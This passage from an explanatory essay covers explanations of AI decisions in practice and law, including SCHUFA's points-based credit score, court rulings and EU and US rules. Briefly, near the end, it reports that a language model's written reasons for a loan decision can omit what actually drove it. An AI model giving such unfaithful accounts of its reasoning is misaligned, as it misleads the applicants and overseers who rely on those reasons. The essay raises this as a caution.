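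Explanations help some people correct a wrong output. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, lay people interpreted radiology reports. On some tasks, both they and the AI were wrong, but they switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's answer. The researchers think the explanations made people reflect on their own decisions.

Showing less of the explanation may also help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that highlighted only the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning. This increased agreement with the model but reduced over-reliance. By contrast, *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that text explanations, visual explanations and a display of the AI's past performance all failed to significantly improve people's ability to tell when to rely on it.

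In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed trials of clinicians working with language models and recommended interfaces that show uncertainty and help users verify answers. A simpler change is to have people answer before they see the model's output. Xu and colleagues had some participants answer first and others see the output first. Final accuracy was about the same, but seeing the output first generally made people more deferential to the model. Among doctors, deference increased most when the output came with written reasons. The share of doctors who were right only when the model was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the output first.

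Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a version of this in which users must commit to a diagnosis before the AI suggests other conditions to consider. But people who have already made up their minds may ignore good advice too. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Having doctors answer first to protect against a bad model may therefore also reduce the benefit of a good one.

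## Surveys and observation of explanations in use

In the experiments in the previous section, researchers gave an explanation to every participant meant to have one. At a bank or a hospital, someone first has to decide whether to produce explanations and then who gets to see them. Interviews suggest that most explanations are never shared outside the team that built the model.

### Engineers as the main users

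Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed people at organisations that had added explanation methods to their machine-learning work. Engineers and data scientists were by far the main users of explanations of single outputs, which they used to check models before release. People affected by a model's decisions seldom saw an explanation.

The engineers wanted to know whether the most important features made sense, which past cases were most similar to the current one, and which was the most similar past case with the opposite outcome. At a lender, an engineer might check whether savings and the late payment have the largest attributions for a refused applicant, then look up the most similar approved borrower. Executives were another audience for explanations. One research scientist told the interviewers that explainability was "strongly advised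 and marketed by higher-ups", and in some organisations it had become a formality.

Many of the organisations thought an explanation had to agree closely with an expert's intuition to succeed. This standard is risky because a team may blame the explanation for any mismatch and keep trying other methods until one agrees with the expert. It would then discard findings such as the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, which was worth finding because it contradicted what doctors knew.

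Even so, engineers are probably best placed to benefit from explanations. Unlike loan applicants, they can follow up a suspicious heat map by swapping the letters on two X-rays, as DeGrave and colleagues did, or by retraining the model without a feature. But they don't always do so. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, cites earlier research by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists often over-trust and misuse explanation tools. Over-reliance can therefore start before a doctor or loan officer is involved, when an engineer accepts a plausible explanation and releases a faulty model.

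### Models that firms buy from others

An engineer can't check a model's weights if another company owns them. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the third survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms were already using AI, up from 58% two years earlier. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% reported a partial understanding, largely because other companies had supplied the models.

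AI use has grown since then. The fourth survey, published in October 2026, found 86% adoption among UK financial firms (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). It also found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, roughly those that matter most to a firm's business (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Third-party models accounted for about a third of all uses of AI in 2024, but these figures don't show that the share has risen, because the 2026 figure covers only high-materiality systems.

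The firms rated their own understanding. A firm that answered "complete" may use a points scheme that its staff can follow, or it may use a complicated model and trust its SHAP values too much. A firm that reported partial understanding could be the more careful one.

What a bank can learn about a model it bought depends on its access. If it can only submit altered applications and receive scores, it can use SHAP, LIME and counterfactual searches, but it can't trace the steps inside the model. It also may not know when the supplier retrains the model, which could make the advice it sent to applicants last month wrong. A simple precaution is to rescore the same few hundred old applications every week and check for changes.

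Foundation models, general-purpose models like those that power chatbots, already made up 17% of AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey. A firm using one may be tempted to accept the model's own written explanation of its answer, which is the least dependable kind of explanation.

### A credit score that people can add up

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people, almost the country's whole adult population. Some 11,000 companies, including banks, phone companies and online shops, can consult this data before they accept a customer. SCHUFA's earlier scores drew on around 100 criteria, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026). In March 2026 it introduced a new score, which adds up points from twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999.

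SCHUFA calls its new score the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks, and says that consumers and companies now see the same number. It says it made the change because the earlier scores dated from 2016, people had since started taking out more small loans and using more comparison websites, and they wanted transparency and control over their data.

The new score is an interpretable model, much like the points scheme described earlier. Each entry is worth the same number of points whatever the other entries are, so nobody needs SHAP to work out how much each one contributed. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists the range of points for each criterion, and SCHUFA publishes the steps within most of these ranges. The table shows the calculation for an imaginary tenant who moved eight months ago and has been looking for a cheaper bank account.

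| Criterion | Possible points | The tenant's record | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | none | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | ten years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | no card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | eight months | 6 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | no credit line | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | two | 44 |
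| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | none | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | no loan | 61 |
| Record on instalment loans | 0–19 | never had one | 9 |
| Property loan, or guarantee for one | 0–55 | none | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **668** |

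The tenant's score of 668 is "acceptable" in the bands given by Expatica, a website for foreign residents, and 41 points below "good", which begins at 709.

The easiest points to recover are those for bank enquiries, which a bank may make to SCHUFA when someone applies for an account or a card. SCHUFA awards 117 points for no such enquiry or new contract in the past twelve months, 82 for one, 44 for two and none for three or more. If the tenant stops applying until both enquiries are more than twelve months old, the score rises by 73 to 741, which is "good". When only the first is that old, the score is 706, three points short of "good". SCHUFA counts all enquiries within 28 days as one, so the tenant would already have had 706 if both enquiries had been made within that period.

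"With no bank enquiries in the past year, your score would be 741" is a counterfactual explanation that the tenant can check by hand, and it shows them a way to raise the score. While the tenant waits for a year to pass without enquiries, the points for staying at the same address also rise. Few of the explanations in the earlier sections are nearly as easy to check and act on.

Although the score is transparent, the decision based on it may not be. The tenant can't work out whether 741 will be enough, because SCHUFA supplies the score but the bank sets the threshold. Jäger notes that banks often apply their own criteria and also look at income and spending.

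### What people complained about

People still complained that they couldn't follow their score after the points were published. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, reports this in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review of cases that people brought to local advice centres between March and May. The centres wrote up the cases that struck them most, so, as vzbv states in a footnote, the review can't show how common such problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. People whose score went up also had little reason to visit an advice centre.

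When SCHUFA's new score came in, some people saw their rating drop from "outstanding" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although neither their finances nor the way they paid their bills had changed. One person complained that their score rose under the old system and fell sharply under the new one a day later. The points table fully explains the new score but not the drop, because consumers couldn't repeat the calculation behind the old score. SCHUFA had correctly told people that the old and new values weren't comparable, but that doesn't explain why their rating dropped. Similarly, a SHAP explanation depends on the reference applicant with which the score is compared.

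Another person had more than €300,000 available and no debts, and felt wronged by a score of 695. None of the twelve criteria in the table measures savings or income, so having more money would not have raised the score.

Other people understood the rules but thought they made no sense. They objected to losing points for moving house, changing to a cheaper provider or never having borrowed. One asked what their flat had to do with their finances. Another, looking at the points for an old credit card, asked whether living on credit for longer was supposed to be better.

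SCHUFA answers the question about the flat by saying that people who have recently moved are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties, but its explanation of the criterion gives no figures. Suppose it stated that 4% of recent movers default, compared with 2% of people who have lived at the same address for ten years. Readers could then judge whether that difference justifies the 57 points that separate eight months at an address from ten years. Some would still object, because they pay their bills and don't see why other movers' defaults should count against them. A clearer explanation of the calculation wouldn't answer their objection, because they are asking for a justification of the rule.

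vzbv reports that replies to individual questions were often general and that some people got no reply. One person disputed the date from which SCHUFA counted their time at their address, and SCHUFA offered to correct it only if they supplied a registration certificate, which they would have to pay for. Under the published points, if the tenant in the table had really lived at the same address for ten years, the correction would add 57 points and raise the score to 725. Wachter and colleagues hoped that explanations would help people contest decisions in this way, but knowing what is wrong doesn't help much if correcting it is slow or costs money.

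People also told the advice centres that they felt forced to choose contracts and providers with their score in mind. Their worry is partly justified. SCHUFA gives the full 99 points to anyone with no more than one enquiry from outside banking in a year, so changing phone company once does not lower the score. A second enquiry more than 28 days from the first lowers it by 28 points. Changing banks lowers it more. Someone with no previous bank enquiries loses 35 points when the new bank makes one. If the account they close was their oldest bank contract, had run for ten years and no longer counts, they lose another 49. Someone with 780 points who switched to save on account fees and lost both amounts would drop to 696, from "outstanding" to "acceptable". Data-protection rules can stop SCHUFA from counting ended contracts indefinitely, and vzbv notes that SCHUFA says it is working on a solution.

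This understanding of the score matches SCHUFA's own advice to choose financial products that one can keep for a long time. A visible rule gives people a way to improve their score, but it also penalizes ordinary decisions that have nothing to do with paying bills.

The complaints are also a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much they value explanations. Someone who says they want to understand their credit score probably imagines reasons they will agree with, and may be furious to learn that the reason is a house move. Surveys that ask people whether they would give up some accuracy for a diagnosis that comes with reasons have the same problem, because people answer without being ill, seeing the reasons or suffering the extra mistakes. Offering real patients both options and seeing which they choose would give better evidence, but it would still show only what they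 prefer, and they may prefer the explanation that misleads them.

### When a readable score gives awkward advice

Even when people know how all the points are awarded, some improvements aren't possible or sensible. Up to 244 of the 999 points depend on how long someone has had an address, a credit card and a bank contract, which nobody can speed up.

Young people feel this most. One 22-year-old complained that the score treated the normal circumstances of their age as risks. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replied that age is not a criterion and that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "outstanding" score. A consumer advice centre says in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* that the complaint is only partly right.

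The points table supports that. A 22-year-old student with a four-year-old bank account, eight months at the same address, no credit card and an otherwise spotless record scores 743. That total includes 23 points for the account, 6 for the address and 24 for having no card. It counts as "good", so youth alone doesn't ruin a score. But "outstanding" starts at 776, and the missing 33 points would have to come mostly from growing older at the same address and the same bank. Counting years of residence while leaving out age is a little like counting postcodes while leaving out nationality, which Amsterdam tried to avoid in its welfare model.

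Taking out a first credit card would lower the student's score for the first year, although an old card is worth up to 81 points. SCHUFA gives 24 points for having no card, none for a first card in its first six months, 14 after that and 23 after a year. The application also counts as a bank enquiry, which takes off 35 points for twelve months. The student's score would therefore fall by 59 to 684 straight away, rise to 698 after six months and reach 742 after a year, one point below where it started (leaving aside any points that other criteria add as time passes). The card would help only from the second year, so taking one out to prepare for a loan application next month would make the score worse.

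Karimi and colleagues described this problem, in which one action changes several features. It arises here even though the model has no interactions and is fully transparent. The table shows what each entry is worth, but the student also has to work out which entries a new card would change.

SCHUFA's table also gives 55 points to anyone who has a property loan or guarantees somebody else's. More oddly, this means the student could reach 798 by guaranteeing a parent's mortgage, promising to repay a debt far beyond their means. SCHUFA reasons that people with such loans default less often, partly because banks examine them carefully beforehand. The loan is therefore a useful sign of someone's finances, but taking one on doesn't improve them. The insulin level in Wachter and colleagues' diabetes model raised the same problem.

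Even SCHUFA's own tips need checking against its points system. Its advice to take one large loan rather than several small ones is sound only if the large loan is fairly short. Taking out three new instalment loans in a year forfeits 66 points, but these come back after a year. Under a different criterion, a loan with more than six years left to run forfeits 61 points until the remaining term falls to six years.

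Parts of the design do let people regain points after a default. SCHUFA calculates no score while a default remains unpaid. Once the person has settled it, they get 100 points instead of 264, then 135 after one year and 152 after two, and SCHUFA deletes the entry after three. Ustun and colleagues recommended something similar for their credit-card model. SCHUFA also says that it has halved the weight of enquiries, from 40% in its current score for banks to around 20%. The points support this, since the two criteria for enquiries can together contribute 216 of the 999.

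The complaints can't show whether people who know the rules pay their bills more reliably, which would be the best argument for publishing the rules. To find out, researchers would have to compare the payments over time of people who see their score with those of similar people who don't. It would also help to know how many people ever look at their points.

### Scores that consumers don't see

A consumer who has followed all of this may still have explained a score that the company isn't using, because SCHUFA is introducing the new one gradually. Jäger reports that about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners were due to use the new score in spring 2026, with half expected to by the end of the year, and that banks won't apply it until 2028. A consumer adviser whom Jäger quotes criticised the transition for leaving people unsure which score a company is using and how SCHUFA calculated it.

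In September 2026 the German broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA also uses scores that consumers don't see. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) summarises their research. Hesse adds that the other models include a separate score for mortgages and that some are more complex than the public one. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request and that SCHUFA denies being less transparent than it claims.

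There may be a good reason for a separate mortgage score. A mortgage runs for decades and involves far more money than a phone contract, so twelve criteria that work well enough for the contract could be too crude for the mortgage. Running both kinds of score on the same past borrowers and publishing the error rates would show whether the hidden scores predict mortgage defaults better. A large improvement would be evidence for the trade-off between accuracy and readability that DARPA assumed in its chart. If there is no improvement, SCHUFA has little reason to keep the hidden scores.

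Until then, the tenant with 668 points who wants a mortgage can't rely on the pencil calculation. Waiting a year would still raise the public score to 741, as the table shows. But if the bank decides by the mortgage score, the tenant has a correct explanation of a number the bank didn't use. The first thing to ask the bank is which score it used.

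## What courts and regulators accept as an explanation

A tenant who asks a bank which score it used may get no answer, or only the name of the score without any reasons. European and American law both give refused borrowers a right to some explanation, but neither requires lenders to disclose their models. The explanation is meant to help borrowers do different things under each law, so a letter that is lawful in one place could be inadequate in the other.

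### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on what this phrase requires. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law by not explaining the assessment properly. The court that had to enforce this finding then asked the Court of Justice what exactly the agency had to tell the customer.

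The Court of Justice answered that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court added that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed much the same eight years earlier, and an explanation card would be one way to give the customer this information.

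A single counterfactual probably doesn't meet the standard. In the running example, "with savings of £5,000 we would have approved you" is true and useful, but it doesn't reveal that the lender also counted a late payment. An applicant who has never paid late wouldn't learn about the mistake and so couldn't correct it. The duty to say which data were used would also apply to the bank that Martens and colleagues imagined, which sent out only the counterfactuals that didn't mention gender. If the bank hid its use of gender, it would break the law in a second way.

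The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match the calculation. The press release doesn't say how to check the match, but the Court's rule on trade secrets could make a check possible. National law can't make a general exception to the right for trade secrets. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer sees. A regulator that gets access to the model this way could run altered applications through it, which would test the explanation much better than reading the company's letter.

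### What SCHUFA won and what it has to explain

The right to an explanation of the logic applies only to automated decisions, and for years credit bureaus argued that they didn't make any. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), describes how banks referred refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a number and the bank decided. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Customers then had to prove what had happened inside the bank.

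Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with this problem on 21 October 2026, in four cases about SCHUFA's older scores. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes one. In 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of the scores it had given companies about him over the previous year. The probabilities that he would meet his obligations, all reported to the same bank, ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain why they differed. An appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him the weights of the criteria that affected his score most and to explain how meaningful the score was.

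SCHUFA won its appeals in all four cases, as Rijo reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (2026), and the Dresden court has to hear them again. The Federal Court ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the calculation only if a company relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with them. The Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man. SCHUFA says that it calculates one of the scores, the "base score", only for consumers' own information and never sends it to companies. If so, it doesn't have to explain that score under the GDPR. The Federal Court also found the Dresden court's wording too vague where it referred to the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and to the score's "meaningfulness".

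The reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. A refused customer now has to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to the company and that the company (or an affiliated one) made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. Six appeal courts had required more proof. The appeal court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg), for example, held in its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025) that it wasn't enough that the score might have influenced the decision, and that a score didn't count as a decision if the bank treated it as one criterion among several and had real discretion.

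Once the presumption holds, SCHUFA has to give a real explanation. In its 2023 letter, it graded each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history, from "++" down to "--". According to Pfitzer, the Federal Court found this insufficient. SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind the grades and how it weighs the types of data against each other. It must also explain obvious discrepancies, such as widely different scores for the same person. It doesn't have to provide a complex formula or describe every step, but it can't refuse to explain simply by calling the method a trade secret.

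Few explanation methods meet the duty to address puzzles. SHAP values would divide the 2.13% and the 22.43% among the features separately, but the man wanted to know why the two scores differed. Comparing the two scores might have told him that the bank had asked for two different kinds of score, or that a new entry had appeared in between.

Hubrig objects that the ruling turns a right to control one's data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards, since people can't examine the calculation until it has lost them a loan or a flat. The complaint seems fair, though people can still ask for a copy of their data and check it for errors. The restriction also excludes everyone the bank accepted. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations for favourable decisions too, and a consumer group that wanted to compare how SCHUFA treats different people would need both. SCHUFA publishes the points for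 its new score anyway, so the ruling matters most for the scores consumers don't see.

### A German law about scores

A month after the judgments, on 20 November 2026, a new section 37a of Germany's data protection act came into force. The parliamentary committee's version of April 2026, in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), requires companies that produce such scores to tell people on request:

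- which of their data and which criteria went into the score
- the relative weights of the categories of criteria and of the individual criteria that influence the score most strongly
- how meaningful the particular score is
- which scores the company produced and who received them.

The second and third items contain the two phrases that the Federal Court had found too vague. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since a judge can interpret a vague law case by case, while a bailiff has to know exactly what a court order requires. Still, "how meaningful" needs interpretation. The committee suggests stating a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who default from people who pay. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A score that ranks a random payer above a random defaulter 86% of the time has a Gini coefficient of 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72. Few consumers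 will know what to do with that number. It also describes the whole scoring system, so it would be the same for every applicant, although the law concerns the particular score. The committee's other suggestion, comparing a person's score with those of other groups in the population, is easier to understand.

The section also bans some data outright, including age, gender, social-media data, payments in and out of bank accounts, and addresses. The committee thought addresses carried a risk of discrimination that the old law had not dealt with properly. SCHUFA's new score awards up to 94 points for time at the current address. The committee didn't mention length of residence in its reasons for the ban, so courts may have to decide whether it counts as address data.

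People can contest a decision based on a score, state their own view and have a human decide. In its cost estimate, the committee assumed that there would be eight million requests for information a year, that 5% of them would reveal something negative, and that 5% of those people would contest the decision. That makes 20,000 cases a year, and the committee allowed 15 minutes for each, including the time to fetch the data and write the reply. This may be enough time to correct a wrong date, but it is hardly enough to reconsider whether a rule suits someone's circumstances.

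Germany's data protection authorities read § 37a BDSG more narrowly than its wording suggests. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), they say it applies directly only to automated decisions as the GDPR defines them. For other scoring, they say companies should still consider its limits on data when weighing their own interests against the consumer's. If courts agree, someone who has not yet been harmed by a score may still be unable to demand its weights.

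### Three European rights side by side

Two other EU rights apply even when the decision wasn't fully automated. One is in the Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, and the other is in the AI Act.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies when** | a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | a lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data | a decision based on a high-risk system's output has such effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
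| **Who explains** | whoever makes the automated decision, including a credit bureau | the lender | the organisation that used the system |
| **What it explains** | the logic, significance and expected consequences | the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The Directive makes it easiest for a borrower to request an explanation, because the borrower needn't show that the score was decisive, or even that the lender refused the loan. However, it doesn't cover the tenant's mortgage, because loans secured on property fall under a different directive.

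Article 86 covers decisions that the GDPR's rule does not, such as a manager's rejection of a job applicant after reading an AI system's ranking. It is less clear whether Article 86 helps borrowers. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) uses credit scoring as an example of the high-risk systems on the Act's list. But *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and concludes that the Directive applies instead for consumer credit.

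Article 86's start date is also uncertain. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The December 2027 date applies to the systems that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, on remedies, so formally it seems to have applied since August 2026. But it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, which were postponed. A rejected job applicant probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

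The three texts leave unclear whether "the logic" means how the model treats people in general or how it treated this person. Górski notes that an adviser to the Court of Justice wanted both, while an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the general weights. General weights can mislead, since a model that gives income half the weight overall may still refuse somebody because of their payment record. The Court of Justice's later wording refers to which of the customer's data the company used and how, so it better fits an account of the individual case.

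To work out which explanation methods suit these duties, Sovrano and colleagues rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then compared the ratings with the AI Act's requirements. SHAP scored 5 both for naming only features that matter and for not missing any, while LIME scored 2 on both. DiCE, the counterfactual method, scored 5 and 3 on these properties, but only 1 for stability. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate the first set of ratings and changed all of them after reading the literature.

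A lender shouldn't put much weight on SHAP's high scores. Fernández-Loría and colleagues built a model in which the feature with the largest SHAP value had no effect on the decision, so a letter naming that feature as the reason for a refusal would be wrong. Sovrano and colleagues say that their results don't prove legal compliance. No method can comply in general, because a court will look at whether the explanation of a particular decision was correct.

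### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant didn't reach the required score or meet its internal standards.

The regulation's official commentary describes two ways to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a points scheme. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The following hypothetical averages apply to the applicant described at the start, who scored 25 and needed 40.

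| | Income | Years in job | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 30 | 5 | −10 | 25 |
| Average of those who just passed | 36 | 7 | −2 | 41 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 8 | −4 | 49 |
| **Shortfall against those who just passed** | **6** | **2** | **8** | **16** |
| **Shortfall against all applicants** | **15** | **3** | **6** | **24** |

The main reason is the missed payment by the first method and low income by the second. For a scheme that only adds points, these shortfalls are the SHAP values with the average as the reference applicant. American regulators were therefore recommending a simple form of attribution long before SHAP existed, and they too left the choice of reference open. That choice hardly matters with three factors, since the lender can list them all, but it matters more with fifty because the commentary advises that more than four reasons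 are unlikely to help.

The commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. A bank that used gender and hid it would therefore break this rule as well as the ban on discrimination. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can cite "length of residence" without saying whether three years would have been enough. An American borrower can therefore receive a lawful letter that gives no idea what to change. The Court of Justice, by contrast, suggests telling Europeans how different data would have changed the result.

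The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 on how this applies to AI. The Bureau said lenders couldn't use an algorithm's complexity to excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. It also warned them not to pick the nearest entry from the regulation's sample checklist when the real reason was something else, such as a detail of the applicant's shopping. It withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The statute, the regulation and the commentary remained, so lenders still owe specific and accurate reasons. But they no longer have a clear statement from the regulator that complicated models get no exception, and they may be less worried that the Bureau will check their reasons.

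Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but revised it before it took effect, and the revised law starts in January 2027. The 2024 version covered AI used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, insurance and loans. It required companies to give the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, including how much the AI contributed and what kinds of data it used. It also required them to let the person correct wrong data and appeal, to a human if feasible, whereas Regulation B requires reasons but provides no appeal.

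### Does the law keep opaque models out of lending?

Regulation B requires a lender to give accurate reasons, and the Court of Justice requires an intelligible account of what the lender actually did with the data. No American or European rule examined here requires a lender to understand every weight, so a lender can use a network with ten million weights if it can meet those two standards. Amodei's claim that the law is an obstacle to using opaque models, for example in mortgage assessment, is therefore only partly right under these rules.

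Whether a lender can test its stated reasons for a decision depends on the model. If a network uses thirty entries from an application form, the lender can replace entries, one at a time and in combination, and run the application again. This takes some computing time but doesn't require examining the network's internals.

Explaining a decision is much harder when a language model reads a whole application, including letters and bank statements. The loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues showed that a language model's written reasons can leave out something that influenced the decision. A bank that copied those reasons into its letters to applicants could unknowingly give false ones, and neither the model's complexity nor its fluency would be a defence. The bank could make the true reasons easier to find by using the language model only to extract figures from the documents and basing the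 decision on a readable score.

The rules may also discourage complicated models without forbidding them. Górski reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough. If a complicated model is only slightly more accurate, a bank has little reason to do the extra work of showing that its explanations are correct.

### When a doctor can check the recommendation

In the United States, medical software that explains its recommendations may not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 2016 law, software that advises doctors isn't a medical device, and so is exempt from that review, if it meets several conditions. One is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

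The FDA's guidance on this test, issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026, gives "the basis" a broad meaning. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, its general logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the software show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing. Much of this information concerns the evidence for the software as a whole, which a list of SHAP values for one patient wouldn't supply.

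The 2026 revision relaxed the policy in one respect. The FDA had previously held that software offering a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, fell outside the exemption. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Spitzer and colleagues' results give this change some support, since wrong advice misled their radiologists most when it came as a list.

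The same experiment gives reason to doubt the legal test, because being able to review GPT-4's steps hardly helped radiologists reject wrong advice. The test requires only that a doctor be able to check the advice, not that doctors do so or that checking works. A developer could therefore meet it with an explanation that mainly makes people agree.

Most of the medical systems in the earlier sections can't qualify for the exemption, however good their explanations are. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a network that reads chest X-rays or photographs of moles counts as a device. Its developer has to show the FDA that it is safe and effective, and a heat map can't replace that evidence.

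### Secret scores in criminal courts

Criminal cases have higher stakes, yet the best-known American ruling accepted less explanation than a refused borrower would get. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen a high-risk score from COMPAS, whose weights are a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of the score, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into it and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. Górski likewise writes that courts accepted the lack of an explanation of the system because the decision had a separate rationale.

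The court barred judges from letting the score determine the sentence. It also required the report containing the score to include warnings, among them that the weights are secret and that studies have raised questions about how the tool treats minority offenders. These warnings give judges a reason for caution but don't show whether the score might be too high or too low.

Checking the inputs is also a limited safeguard. A Dutch prisoner could have confirmed every fact that went into OxRec without discovering that the software combined them wrongly. Loomis had no way to find that kind of error.

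Some later courts have given defendants more information. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeal court ruled for a man on probation who had seen only a summary of the risk assessment used to decide how closely to supervise him. He couldn't challenge its accuracy without the details. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court required the makers of a program that analyses mixed DNA samples to let the defence's experts examine its source code, under an order protecting the trade secret. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), another New Jersey panel granted a defendant information about the facial recognition search that had led the police to him, including the system's error rates.

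These rulings don't overturn *Loomis*, because they come from other states and two of them concern evidence of guilt, where defendants have stronger rights than at sentencing. They do complicate the Court of Justice's view that an algorithm is not an explanation. Source code is useless to most phone customers, but a defence expert can use it to find a mistake that no plain summary would reveal. A person facing prison may need both a plain summary to understand the decision and the source code to test it.

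### Does the law need an explanation or a justification?

Górski argues that explanations of a model's workings are the wrong thing to ask for. When a judge convicts someone, people expect reasons based on the facts and the law, and they assess the judgment by those reasons, not by which neurons fired or what mood the judge was in. Górski borrows two terms from the philosophy of science, calling how someone reached a conclusion the context of discovery and how they defend it the context of justification. On this view, SHAP and LIME describe the context of discovery. Engineers can use them to look for faults, but lawyers in earlier studies by Górski and others didn't know how to interpret highlighted passages and found the explanations unlike anything they normally worked with.

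Giving consumers such output therefore creates what Górski calls a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender formally complies but the consumer learns nothing they can act on. A lender should instead justify the refusal by setting out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them. Górski compares a credit score to an expert's testimony. A Polish judge who follows an expert can't simply write that the expert decided the case, and a bank shouldn't be able to simply say that the score decided the application.

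The complaints about losing SCHUFA points for moving house support much of this, because the people complaining already had the explanation and wanted a justification. The American rule is almost the opposite of Górski's proposal, since it requires the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

But people can't contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. Górski partly accepts this, noting that an explanation can reveal that a model discriminates by age, which the applicant can then use in court. A justification written separately from the calculation might never mention age. The lender imagined by Martens and colleagues gave a respectable justification, stable employment, that its model didn't use. OxRec is a real case of this mismatch. The probation service could have defended its use of the tool by citing the published research, but that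 defence would have been sound only for the published formula, not for the software officers were using.

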